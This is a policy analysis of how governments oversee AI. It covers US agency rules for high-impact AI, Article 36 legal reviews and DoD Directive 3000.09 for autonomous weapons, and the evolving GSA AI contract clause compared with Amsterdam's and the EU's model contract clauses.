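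OPM's reasoning would hold if officials reviewed each case independently. Green's evidence suggests that people often do not, and an official with 300 applications and an AI summary of each has little time to do so. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job and still be exempt from the safeguards. Under OPM's reasoning, the fraud tool would also no longer count as high-impact once an investigator read the file.

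A month later, a dispute arose at the Small Business Administration (SBA) over a pilot that used AI to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general seems right, because OMB's list mentions both loans and fraud detection.

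The pilot was also missing from the SBA's inventory. The agency had no working process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. GAO (2026) had found that the SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026 and that officials couldn't explain why it had not published earlier ones. The SBA has since agreed to all of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

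Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported in September that the Internal Revenue Service had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. By early December, OMB had apparently not published instructions for the 2026 inventory.

### How much the rules can stop

Some evidence supports the view that these rules actually restrict which AI uses go ahead. The VA, which has by far the most high-impact uses, reported on every safeguard for those in operation and pulled back four others. Labor said it had stopped the uses that fell short. Most higher-risk uses kept their label when the administration changed, even though the new administration wanted faster adoption. The inspector general could tell the SBA that it was wrong because OMB had listed the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

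But these examples mostly come from agencies that accepted the label, and an agency that rejects it can use the tool without the required safeguards. Agencies put 110 uses in the "presumed but not high-impact" category, while waivers were almost unknown. Some of the 110 surely belong there. Still, the imbalance is to be expected when an official who wants a tool can remove seven safeguards with one notice but needs the chief AI officer's personal decision to waive a single one. The chief AI officer also has the job of promoting AI, so that review may not be very strict.

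It is hard to say how many agencies are deliberately classifying AI uses as not high-impact to avoid the rules, because the test is vague enough for honest officials to get it wrong. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. The easier test would clearly cover the fraud tool, the résumé screener and the scholarship scorer. It would also cover many harmless uses, such as a search tool that a caseworker opens once, so agencies that are already late with 445 high-impact uses would have far more to assess.

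A simpler change would be to treat removing a label like a waiver. The chief AI officer would have to approve the removal personally, publish the reasons, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year. Customs and Border Protection would then have had to explain why its identity service no longer needed safeguards, rather than simply deleting them from the list. This change would not address uses that are missing from an inventory, such as the SBA's fraud pilot before the inspector general found it.

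## Reviews before a weapon is acquired or fielded

The US safeguards for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems, which include the computers inside weapons. Weapons come under a much older kind of review. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets, governments agreed to consult again as science produced new arms. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the only other treaty provision that refers to legal reviews of new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The campaign group Article 36 is named after this provision.

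### The duty in Article 36

The duty covers new weapons and new ways of fighting, from their "study, development, acquisition or adoption" onwards. A state that has joined the Protocol must determine whether using the weapon or method would break the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, "in some or all circumstances". The words "acquisition or adoption" mean that a state can't skip the review because another country designed the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that this is one of the few rules of the laws of war that also apply in peacetime, which is when most armies buy their weapons.

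The Protocol leaves each state to decide how to conduct the review. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, an undated page written after 2006, reports that only a few countries are known to have set up formal procedures, although more than 170 states have joined the Protocol. More may have them, since Article 36 does not require states to publish anything about their reviews.

Common standards for these reviews may eventually come from the United Nations. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Unless the text sets minimum standards for reviews, each state will keep reviewing its own weapons by its own methods.

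### A review of a drone

Suppose a small country's army wants to buy a drone that circles over an area, recognises armoured vehicles and dives into them without an operator's approval. The ICRC recommends starting the review as early as possible, and in any case finishing it before anyone uses the weapon. For a buyer, that should mean before it signs the contract.

The reviewers first need information from the maker: what the warhead does, which vehicles the software learned to recognise, how the maker tested it and how it fails. Lawyers can't assess all this alone, so the army should also involve engineers and doctors, in line with the ICRC's call for a "rigorous and multidisciplinary review".

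The reviewers then apply three legal tests. They check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon outright, whether the weapon causes soldiers unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate. A weapon is indiscriminate if troops cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. In a leaflet, the ICRC also encourages states to consider whether another weapon could do the same job. The drone has an ordinary warhead, so it probably passes the first two tests, but the third depends on how well its software distinguishes tanks from tractors.

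In its tests, the maker showed the drone 1,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The drone identified 950 of the armoured vehicles and 20 of the civilian ones as targets, so about 2% of the vehicles it would have attacked were civilian. But the army expects to use the drone in a border district with 20 enemy armoured vehicles and 400 tractors and lorries. At the same error rates, the drone would pick out 19 armoured vehicles and eight civilian ones, so about 30% of its targets would be civilian. The maker's figures can therefore mislead the buyer even if the maker reported them honestly. If the maker tested in a desert and the district is forest, the error rates will probably differ too.

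The review can end in approval, a demand for changes, restrictions on use, or a halt to the purchase. The ICRC holds that the decision must take effect in the procurement process, so the reviewers can't merely advise. In the drone's case, they might allow its use only where nearly all civilians have left. With ten civilian vehicles in the area instead of 400, only about 1% of its targets would be civilian. If the maker will not explain how it tested the drone, the reviewers have a good reason to refuse it, because they can't make the determination that Article 36 requires.

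A small army will struggle to check the maker's numbers itself, since realistic trials need tanks, tractors and a suitable forest. It could send the maker its own unlabelled pictures and score the results, but that wouldn't test how the drone copes with smoke or jamming. Sharing trials with allies would be better, although an ally's trials may not match the buyer's terrain.

### Which weapons need senior approval in the United States

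The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it buys or modifies autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires senior officials to review some of these weapons.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The small country's drone would be autonomous because its operator chooses only a type of vehicle and an area.

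Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they fall into one of three groups:

- weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, and that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- similar weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval either, provided they have no autonomous mode.

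All three officials at each stage must approve the weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgement** | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
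| **Limits** | The weapon is designed to finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Operators have clear procedures to switch functions on and off, and someone monitors changes in conditions |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly |
| **Law** | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

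When formal development begins, after the early design work, a weapon is still fairly easy to change. The directive requires both reviews if the department develops a weapon and then fields it, which suggests that a weapon bought as a finished product needs only the second. That would save time, but nobody would have examined the design while it was easy to change.

These reviews are more independent than those in civilian agencies because the armed service that wants a weapon submits it for review but does not make the final decision. In a civilian agency, the manager who wants a tool may also sign off on its risks. If the three officials do not approve a weapon, the directive's flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

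The criteria are less strict than they sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive does not require an operator to approve each target, although an official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

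### The waiver and the public record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the officials who would conduct them may request a waiver. Read literally, the waiver provision leaves in place the separate duties to test the weapon and check that it is legal. Human Rights Watch (2023) still counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

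Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, although the department can put details in a classified annex.

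Very little is known publicly about the reviews themselves. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo one. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for updating the directive, confirmed in 2022 that this was still true. In August 2023 another official said that the department had "started that process", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department would not discuss any particular weapon, so outsiders do not know whether it has ever rejected one.

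A decade without a review could mean that the rules worked by leading designers to keep an operator in charge of choosing targets. It could equally mean that few weapons met the definition, or that the exemptions covered those that did. For example, the Phalanx guns that have defended US ships for decades appear to fit the first exemption. Congress is better placed to judge because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department must send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

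The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By early December the department had apparently not announced a new version. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, including friendly fire on US troops (Gallego 2026). But a yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

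### Weapons that change after approval

A reviewer approves a particular version of a weapon. If the maker then retrains the software that recognises targets, the weapon looks the same but may attack different things.

Under the directive, a weapon needs new senior reviews if it differs "substantially" from what officials approved. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, or in the countermeasures the enemy is likely to use. So moving a weapon from desert to forest could require a new review even if its software has not changed. Smaller changes still need tests to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require new tests.

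It is hard to say when a difference becomes substantial. Suppose each update to the small country's drone increases how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets by a tenth, so the first update takes the rate from 2% to 2.2%. No single update looks important, but after ten the rate is 5.2%, and in the border district the drone would pick out about 21 civilian vehicles for every 19 armoured ones. Testers would miss this if they compared each version only with the one before. They need to compare each version with the one the reviewers approved, and set in advance the error rate that triggers a new review.

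The objection to repeat reviews is that they are slow. An enemy can learn to fool the drone with painted plywood within days, and a drone that waits months for permission to adapt may be useless or more dangerous. For a similar reason, the directive requires fast reprogramming so that the department can promptly correct unintended behaviour. It therefore encourages automated tests and simulations whenever feasible. These can check an update overnight, but only for problems that someone thought to test for.

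A buyer could also require that the weapon not learn while in use, so that it changes only when the maker releases an update. This makes the approved version much easier to identify, but it does not help if the battlefield changes, which is why the directive also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service.

Retesting takes staff and money. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

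### Limits on place and time

Reviewers who cannot predict how a weapon will behave in every setting can restrict where and for how long it operates. The small country's reviewers did this when they confined the drone to an almost empty district. Limiting its operation to an hour would also help, because the commander knows roughly who is in the area at launch but not who will be there the next day.

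Such limits depend on good information about civilians, which is often lacking in war. For example, people may return for their animals to a district that is believed to be empty. Commanders under pressure may also stretch limits that officials wrote in peacetime. The directive addresses part of this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the approved or exempt uses without specific approval.

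According to the Congressional Research Service, one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications fail. But if jamming cuts off a weapon's communications, it cannot receive instructions from an operator when it reaches the edge of its permitted area, so the only safe design is one that stops attacking at that point. An army that adopts this design will lose some drones and miss some targets.

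### Software that only recommends targets

Some military AI searches images and messages and gives officers a list of suggested targets, but does not fire weapons itself. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS. This use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing on Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses, notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

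Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". It classifies weapons that suggest or rank targets for an operator as semi-autonomous, so they need testing but not senior approval. The same ranking software on a computer at headquarters might not count as part of a weapon, and the directive would then not require testing either. The civilian rules on high-impact AI would also not apply, because the software would be part of a national security system.

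Article 36 lets reviewers examine more than weapons because it also covers a "means or method of warfare". An army has arguably adopted a new method if it changes how it chooses targets. But a state that prefers a narrow reading can reply that officers have always used lists and maps, and that the officer who approves a strike must obey the law whatever the software suggests. That reply is weak when an officer has a minute to check each name on a list of hundreds.

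CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. A more cautious article in Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul. A broad definition could oblige senior officials to review weather forecasts and translation tools, since these also inform attacks. It would be more practical to review any software that names or ranks people, buildings or vehicles for attack, wherever it runs. Reviewers could then test the software and the officers together on past cases, including some with outdated data, to see how often the officers notice it.

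## What contract clauses let a buyer require

Testers need to know that a drone's software has changed before they can compare the new version with the one reviewers approved. A benefits agency that rents a language model has the same problem. The developer can change the model overnight, and the agency's staff may notice only that the summaries read a little differently. Often only the contract obliges anyone to tell the agency about the change.

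### Turning a request into a duty

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys the fraud tool, and the contract includes the sentence "The supplier will keep the agency informed of significant changes to the AI." The agency could almost never show that the supplier had broken this promise.

Part of the problem is that "significant change to the AI" is undefined. It might mean a new model, a retrained one, or a new hidden instruction that the product company adds to every request. A supplier that is reluctant to disclose a change will prefer the narrowest definition.

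The sentence also lacks a deadline and a named recipient. A usable clause would require the supplier to write to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, at least 30 days before the change. If the supplier "must" give notice, failing to do so is a breach, but if it only has to use "reasonable efforts", the agency must show that the supplier didn't try hard enough.

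The agency then needs evidence, such as a description of the change and the supplier's test results or, better, the chance to run its own tests. It also needs a remedy, such as the right to suspend the tool, withhold payment, end the contract or recover its costs. Federal contracts already contain general remedies for breach, so an AI clause mostly adds specific ones.

The product company can pass on only the news it receives, so it has to get the same promise from the model's developer. This kind of term, which a main contractor must impose on its subcontractors, is called a flow-down. Finally, the supplier's standard terms probably let it change the product whenever it likes, so the buyer and supplier have to agree which document takes precedence.

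### The memos behind the federal clause

The Office of Management and Budget's memo on buying AI, M-25-22, lists the subjects that agencies' AI contracts should cover, including data ownership, vendor lock-in and continued testing, but leaves most of the wording to the agencies. Suppliers may not train publicly or commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The law firm Bradley (2026) notes that the memo directs all agencies to adopt requirements like those in GSA's clause.

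Another memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, applies only to large language models. It implements an executive order that lets agencies buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, agencies must at least request the supplier's acceptable use policy and its model, system or data cards, in which developers describe what they built. The executive order also makes a supplier pay the cost of decommissioning its system if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time.

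GSA combined these demands in a single clause, 552.239-7001, for its contracting officers to insert in contracts. GSA's draft of 6 March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also required suppliers to provide the information an agency needs for its impact assessment under M-25-21. That would have helped with a problem that Canada's questionnaire doesn't solve, which is that officials who can't get an answer from a supplier only score fewer points.

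### One clause in three versions

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. In late September it issued the final text as a "class deviation", which applies before GSA has completed formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the text at once and could choose to add it to existing contracts. The text took effect on 19 October.

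| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Record of the system's steps | Summary with reasons for model choices and full sources | Disclosure of intermediate steps | Summary of the steps that the system performs and records |
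| Government testing | Own benchmarks, at any time | Own benchmarks | Own benchmarks, with the supplier's best efforts to provide tools |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap for the contracting officer to fill in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The change of scope matters most for the fraud tool. The March draft would have covered the whole product, but since June the clause has covered only large language models. If the tool ranks claims with an ordinary statistical model, the clause does not cover the ranking. It would still apply to the language model that writes the explanations, provided that the explanations are a material feature. The agency would then have ready-made terms for the explanations but have to write its own for the ranking, which is more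 dangerous because investigators use it to choose whom to visit. Companies had a fair complaint that the March draft covered too much, but GSA narrowed it by type of technology instead of by likely harm.

For office software, by contrast, GSA broadened the clause. The June draft exempted a language model inside a "common commercial product" such as a word processor. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the exemption was too narrow, and asked GSA to extend it to large business software with built-in AI assistants. The final text instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which should help agencies control AI that arrives inside familiar software. However, the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause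 as "self-deleting" when the government neither requires nor uses a product's language-model features. An agency that buys a case-management program without AI, and gets AI in an update a year later, may have to argue about whether the clause applies again.

The clause exempts companies' internal use of chatbots, such as a consultant drafting a report with one, as long as the government doesn't receive or access the tool. The contracting officer can decide otherwise.

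### What happened to human oversight

The March draft required the supplier to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the system reasoned in steps, searched for documents or acted as an agent, it had to summarise those steps. The summary had to include the main decision points, which model handled the request and why, and the sources it used, with direct links and relevant excerpts.

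*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the final version of this contract paragraph. The supplier must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, model choices, retrieval sources and any access by human reviewers, through a documented software interface with an audit trail for administrators. This duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the supplier may make its best efforts to develop it and provide an interim substitute.

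So traceability survived in a weaker form. Zava's account includes no duty to give the government a way to intervene while the system is working, which was the part of the March paragraph closest to control in the ordinary sense. A record is still useful. Suppose a claimant sent a letter reporting her change of address, and the tool's summary of her file left this out. A list of the documents the tool retrieved would show whether her letter was among them. An investigator who checked the list could correct the file, and an agency that found 20 such cases could change the tool's settings.

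The supplier's duty covers only what a system "records", so the supplier can shrink that duty by logging less. An agency can guard against this by listing the records it needs in the order. Although the final text states that the summaries are "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", a tidy account of the system's steps could still make an official overconfident about what the system can do.

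### The licence and the ban on refusals

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require anyone to retrain a model. A supplier would therefore have had to remove filters added for policy reasons, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense over similar wording.

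A licence this broad would have weakened the buyer's internal controls. An agency could have bought the tool to summarise benefit claims and then used it to screen job applicants without changing the contract, so no contracting officer would have asked why. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. Under that wording, a new use needs new terms, which gives someone a reason to review whether the tool should be used that way.

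The June draft kept the ban on refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) listed the ban among the provisions that had hardly changed since March. Will's account of the changes between June and the final text mentions neither the licence nor refusals.

### Who owns what goes in and comes out

In all three versions, the government's data include what officials enter and what the model produces. The March and June drafts gave the government ownership of both and barred suppliers from using either to train or improve models. Under those drafts, the fraud tool's supplier could not use claimants' bank details to train a product it sells to banks.

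The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that an output might contain a company's older material, such as a reference library the model consults, and that the government would then own that material. GSA accepted much of this objection. The final definition of outputs excludes the supplier's underlying material and other companies' proprietary data, and protects material the supplier develops independently during the contract.

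Usage records were harder to classify. A list of times and request counts contains no claimant's name, but a sudden rise in requests from one office might reveal that the agency is investigating a particular town. At GSA's listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman proposed a test with three questions: does the information exist because of government use, does it reveal how the government operates, and could someone work that out by combining several records? The final text contains a very similar definition. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Tillipman thinks this definition makes the line clearer, though work remains.

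### Truthful and neutral models

The "unbiased AI" terms drew the sharpest criticism. The March draft required a supplier to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its system was truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan", and that it did not favour "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. In June, GSA dropped the example but made the duty stricter by requiring that the supplier "must ensure" these qualities.

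The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement answered that no language model can guarantee truthful output, because inventing facts is a known limitation of the technology. It also argued that nobody can test objectively for "ideological dogmas". A company that configured a model exactly as the contract required could still be liable for something the developer had trained into it. These objections seem right. If every supplier is in breach from the start, the government has grounds to punish whichever one it dislikes.

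The final text instead requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the change, telling Will that the earlier requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. Parts of the earlier requirement remain. Suppliers must, on request, document how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them. The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy wording to put political pressure on a supplier, though less easily than before.

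None of the versions specifies how accurate the benefits agency's tool has to be, so the agency has to write that requirement into its own order. For example, it could collect 200 closed files, each containing a fact that cleared the claimant, and require the tool's summaries to mention that fact for at least 190 of them. The general clause gives the agency the right to run this test on the system as its staff use it, and under the March draft the agency could keep the test files secret from the supplier.

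### Who answers for somebody else's model

A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and the company that signs a federal AI contract is often not the one that made the model. The March draft therefore made the contractor responsible for every provider's compliance. In June, GSA wrote separate flow-down clauses for the developer, operator, integrator and service provider. A contractor could show that it had met its obligation by passing the terms on or by getting a written attestation from each company.

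The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither route would work, because the big model companies don't negotiate their standard terms or write attestations for individual customers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Nvidia argued that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data or know that an agency is using its model, so it cannot comply with terms about handling the data.

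GSA moved towards Nvidia's view that duties should apply to the companies that handle the data. It dropped the four roles from the final text, and a contractor must pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data and do AI work on the product, such as developing, deploying or operating it. The contractor now has to make "best efforts" to vet these companies. Under the June version, it had to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, but now it has to report only material violations.

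The clause's precedence over other terms causes trouble for the same reason. The final clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and click-through terms. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the March draft would have overridden even terms the government had already accepted. The override settles conflicts between the agency and its contractor, but it doesn't change the contractor's separate agreement with the model's developer, which may still let the developer change the model without warning. A reseller can therefore breach its federal contract because of a change the developer made.

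The companies are right that a reseller can't tell a model developer what to do. But if nobody with a federal contract is responsible for the model, the agency's requirements don't bind anyone who can carry them out. The Coalition itself proposed a better solution, in which GSA would negotiate government terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that contractors may use. GSA already negotiates prices with several of these companies through OneGov, and it could negotiate notice and testing in the same meetings.

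### Amsterdam's clauses and the European model

European buyers can copy the publicly available standard clauses that the city of Amsterdam began developing in 2018 for its own purchases of algorithmic systems. The clauses separate three duties that are often all called "transparency". The supplier must explain the choices and data behind a system, disclose enough of its technical workings for inspection, and help the city explain to a resident how the system reached a result in her case. This separation makes trade secrets easier to negotiate, because a company can let an auditor read its code in confidence while the resident gets a plain explanation without any code.

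The *EU model contractual AI clauses* are voluntary and grew out of Amsterdam's. The European Commission's platform for public buyers published an updated version in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and closely follows what the EU's AI Act requires of suppliers. The light version is for other systems and leaves out duties from the Act's high-risk procedure, such as the formal conformity assessment.

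A European benefits office that used the full version for the fraud tool could require the following:

- **Data.** The supplier must train and test the system on data that are relevant and representative for its purpose, which would give the office grounds to object if the tool had learned only from another country's claimants.
- **Explanation.** The supplier must help the office to explain a result to the person concerned, including the main factors and what would have changed the outcome. A claimant might learn that her claim ranked high because of a shared bank account, and that it would have ranked below the cut-off without one.
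- **Human oversight.** The supplier must design the system so that staff can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Audit.** The office, or someone acting for it, may check whether the supplier is keeping its promises.

These duties fit the fraud tool better than GSA's do because they cover the ranking model as well as the language model, and they include the power to intervene, which is missing from Zava's account of GSA's final text. They could also take effect before the Act's rules for high-risk systems in public benefits, which start in December 2027, because a supplier that signs the clauses today is bound by them under the contract.

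The European text is weaker on remedies. It contains no terms on liability, payment, acceptance or intellectual property, because it is designed to be attached to a main contract that covers them. A small office that attaches it to a supplier's standard contract may secure excellent obligations but find the supplier's liability for breaching them limited to one month's fees. The American clause imposes fewer duties to explain, but it includes a right to suspend and a figure for costs.

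Audits and benchmarks also produce different evidence. An auditor can read the supplier's records and find that nobody tested the tool on disabled claimants. A benchmark needs less cooperation from the supplier and can run every night, but it finds only the faults someone thought to look for.

### How each text handles a change of model

M-25-22 advises agencies to require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features or components to something the agency has already bought. The advice is aimed at AI added through updates. The memo binds agencies rather than suppliers, so a supplier has to give notice only if its contract requires it.

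GSA's March draft required the supplier to give 30 days' notice before making planned changes to the AI systems it had disclosed or bringing in a new provider. If a change materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made the output less truthful, the supplier had to report it within seven days of identifying it. Before retiring a model, the supplier had to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the replacement alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The parties to an individual order could revise all these deadlines, but not the terms on human oversight, so a supplier could have negotiated away the notice with an agency that was eager to buy.

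In June GSA extended the 30-day notice requirement to cover adding, replacing or materially changing any language model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that a contractor often learns of a change only when the developer publishes release notes, and asked GSA to limit the requirement to changes a contractor knows about or could reasonably discover.

The final text keeps the seven-day rule and the 30-day and 15-day trial periods. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava gives a real example of how much time this might leave. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor under these terms would have had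 until 7 October to tell the agency, which would then have had 54 days to test the successor. That is enough time, but only because Anthropic gave 61 days' notice. If a developer gave a week's notice, the agency might not hear until the day the model was retired.

A trial period is useful only if the agency has something to test with, such as the 200 closed files described earlier. Suppose the old model's summaries mention the clearing fact for 188 of those files and the new model's for 170. The share of summaries that omit it has risen from 6% to 15%, which is unlikely to be chance, and the agency learns this while it can still object, switch products or tell investigators to read the full files.

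Changes to a model are harder to catch when its name stays the same. The seven-day reporting period starts when the supplier identifies the problem, so a supplier that doesn't check for problems has no duty to report them. The benefits agency investigates about 40 claims a week. If the supplier takes six weeks to notice that the summaries have got worse and another week to report it, investigators will have read about 280 summaries by then. Suppliers who test carefully will also report more problems than careless ones, and an agency that punishes each report will soon get fewer. Running its own benchmark every week protects the agency better than the notice does.

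The European clauses require the supplier to update the technical documentation and the instructions for use after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change after delivery that affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The buyer can compare the new documents with the old and send in an auditor if something looks wrong. A buyer that wants 30 days to run tests should put that period in the main contract.

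| Text | What the buyer gets when a model changes | If the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Advice to require notice before new AI features arrive | Depends on the contract that the agency writes |
| GSA, final text | A report within seven days of identifying harm, and a trial of the successor if the supplier can arrange it | The agency can suspend use or rely on its general contract rights |
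| EU model clauses | Updated documents after a substantial modification, and a right to audit | Depends on the main contract |

### Suspension, money and who enforces

Suspension is probably the strongest remedy in GSA's clause. Until June, the government could suspend a system until the supplier had dealt with "performance issues", and a supplier could dispute whether there were any. Under the final text, the government may suspend use "at any time". The benefits agency could switch off the explanations as soon as its benchmark score fell, without first proving a breach. An official could also suspend a model for a bad reason, such as an answer that embarrassed a minister or cabinet secretary, and the clause would give the supplier little basis to object.

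The financial remedy is smaller. In the March and June drafts, a supplier owed decommissioning costs only if the government ended the contract over the unbiased AI principles, so a supplier that hid a harmful change of model would not have owed them under that provision. The June draft left the amount of its cap on these costs blank, and industry groups objected that bidders couldn't estimate the risk. The Coalition also asked for a fixed period in which to correct a fault. GSA set the cap at 25% of the value of the affected order. If an order is worth $2 million and removing the system costs $800,000, the supplier pays at most $500,000 and the agency covers the rest.

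The cap makes this remedy almost worthless when the AI is very cheap. Google still charges agencies $0.47 for Gemini. If the clause applied to an order at that price, Google's liability for decommissioning would be capped at about 12 cents, even though an agency that had built its daily work around the product might spend a great deal of money replacing it.

The final clause has had little time to lead to audits, suspensions or terminations. By early December 2026 it had been in effect for less than seven weeks, and contracts signed earlier contain it only if a contracting officer has added it. GSA planned to add it in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of standing contracts that agencies order from. Critics and supporters of the June draft had no record of its use, so they argued mostly about how the text would work.

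Agencies will probably enforce it unevenly. Much of the information about breaches comes from the contractor, which has to report its own material violations. The contracting officer who receives a report may manage dozens of other contracts and know little about language models. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often left terms unchanged even when they regretted them.

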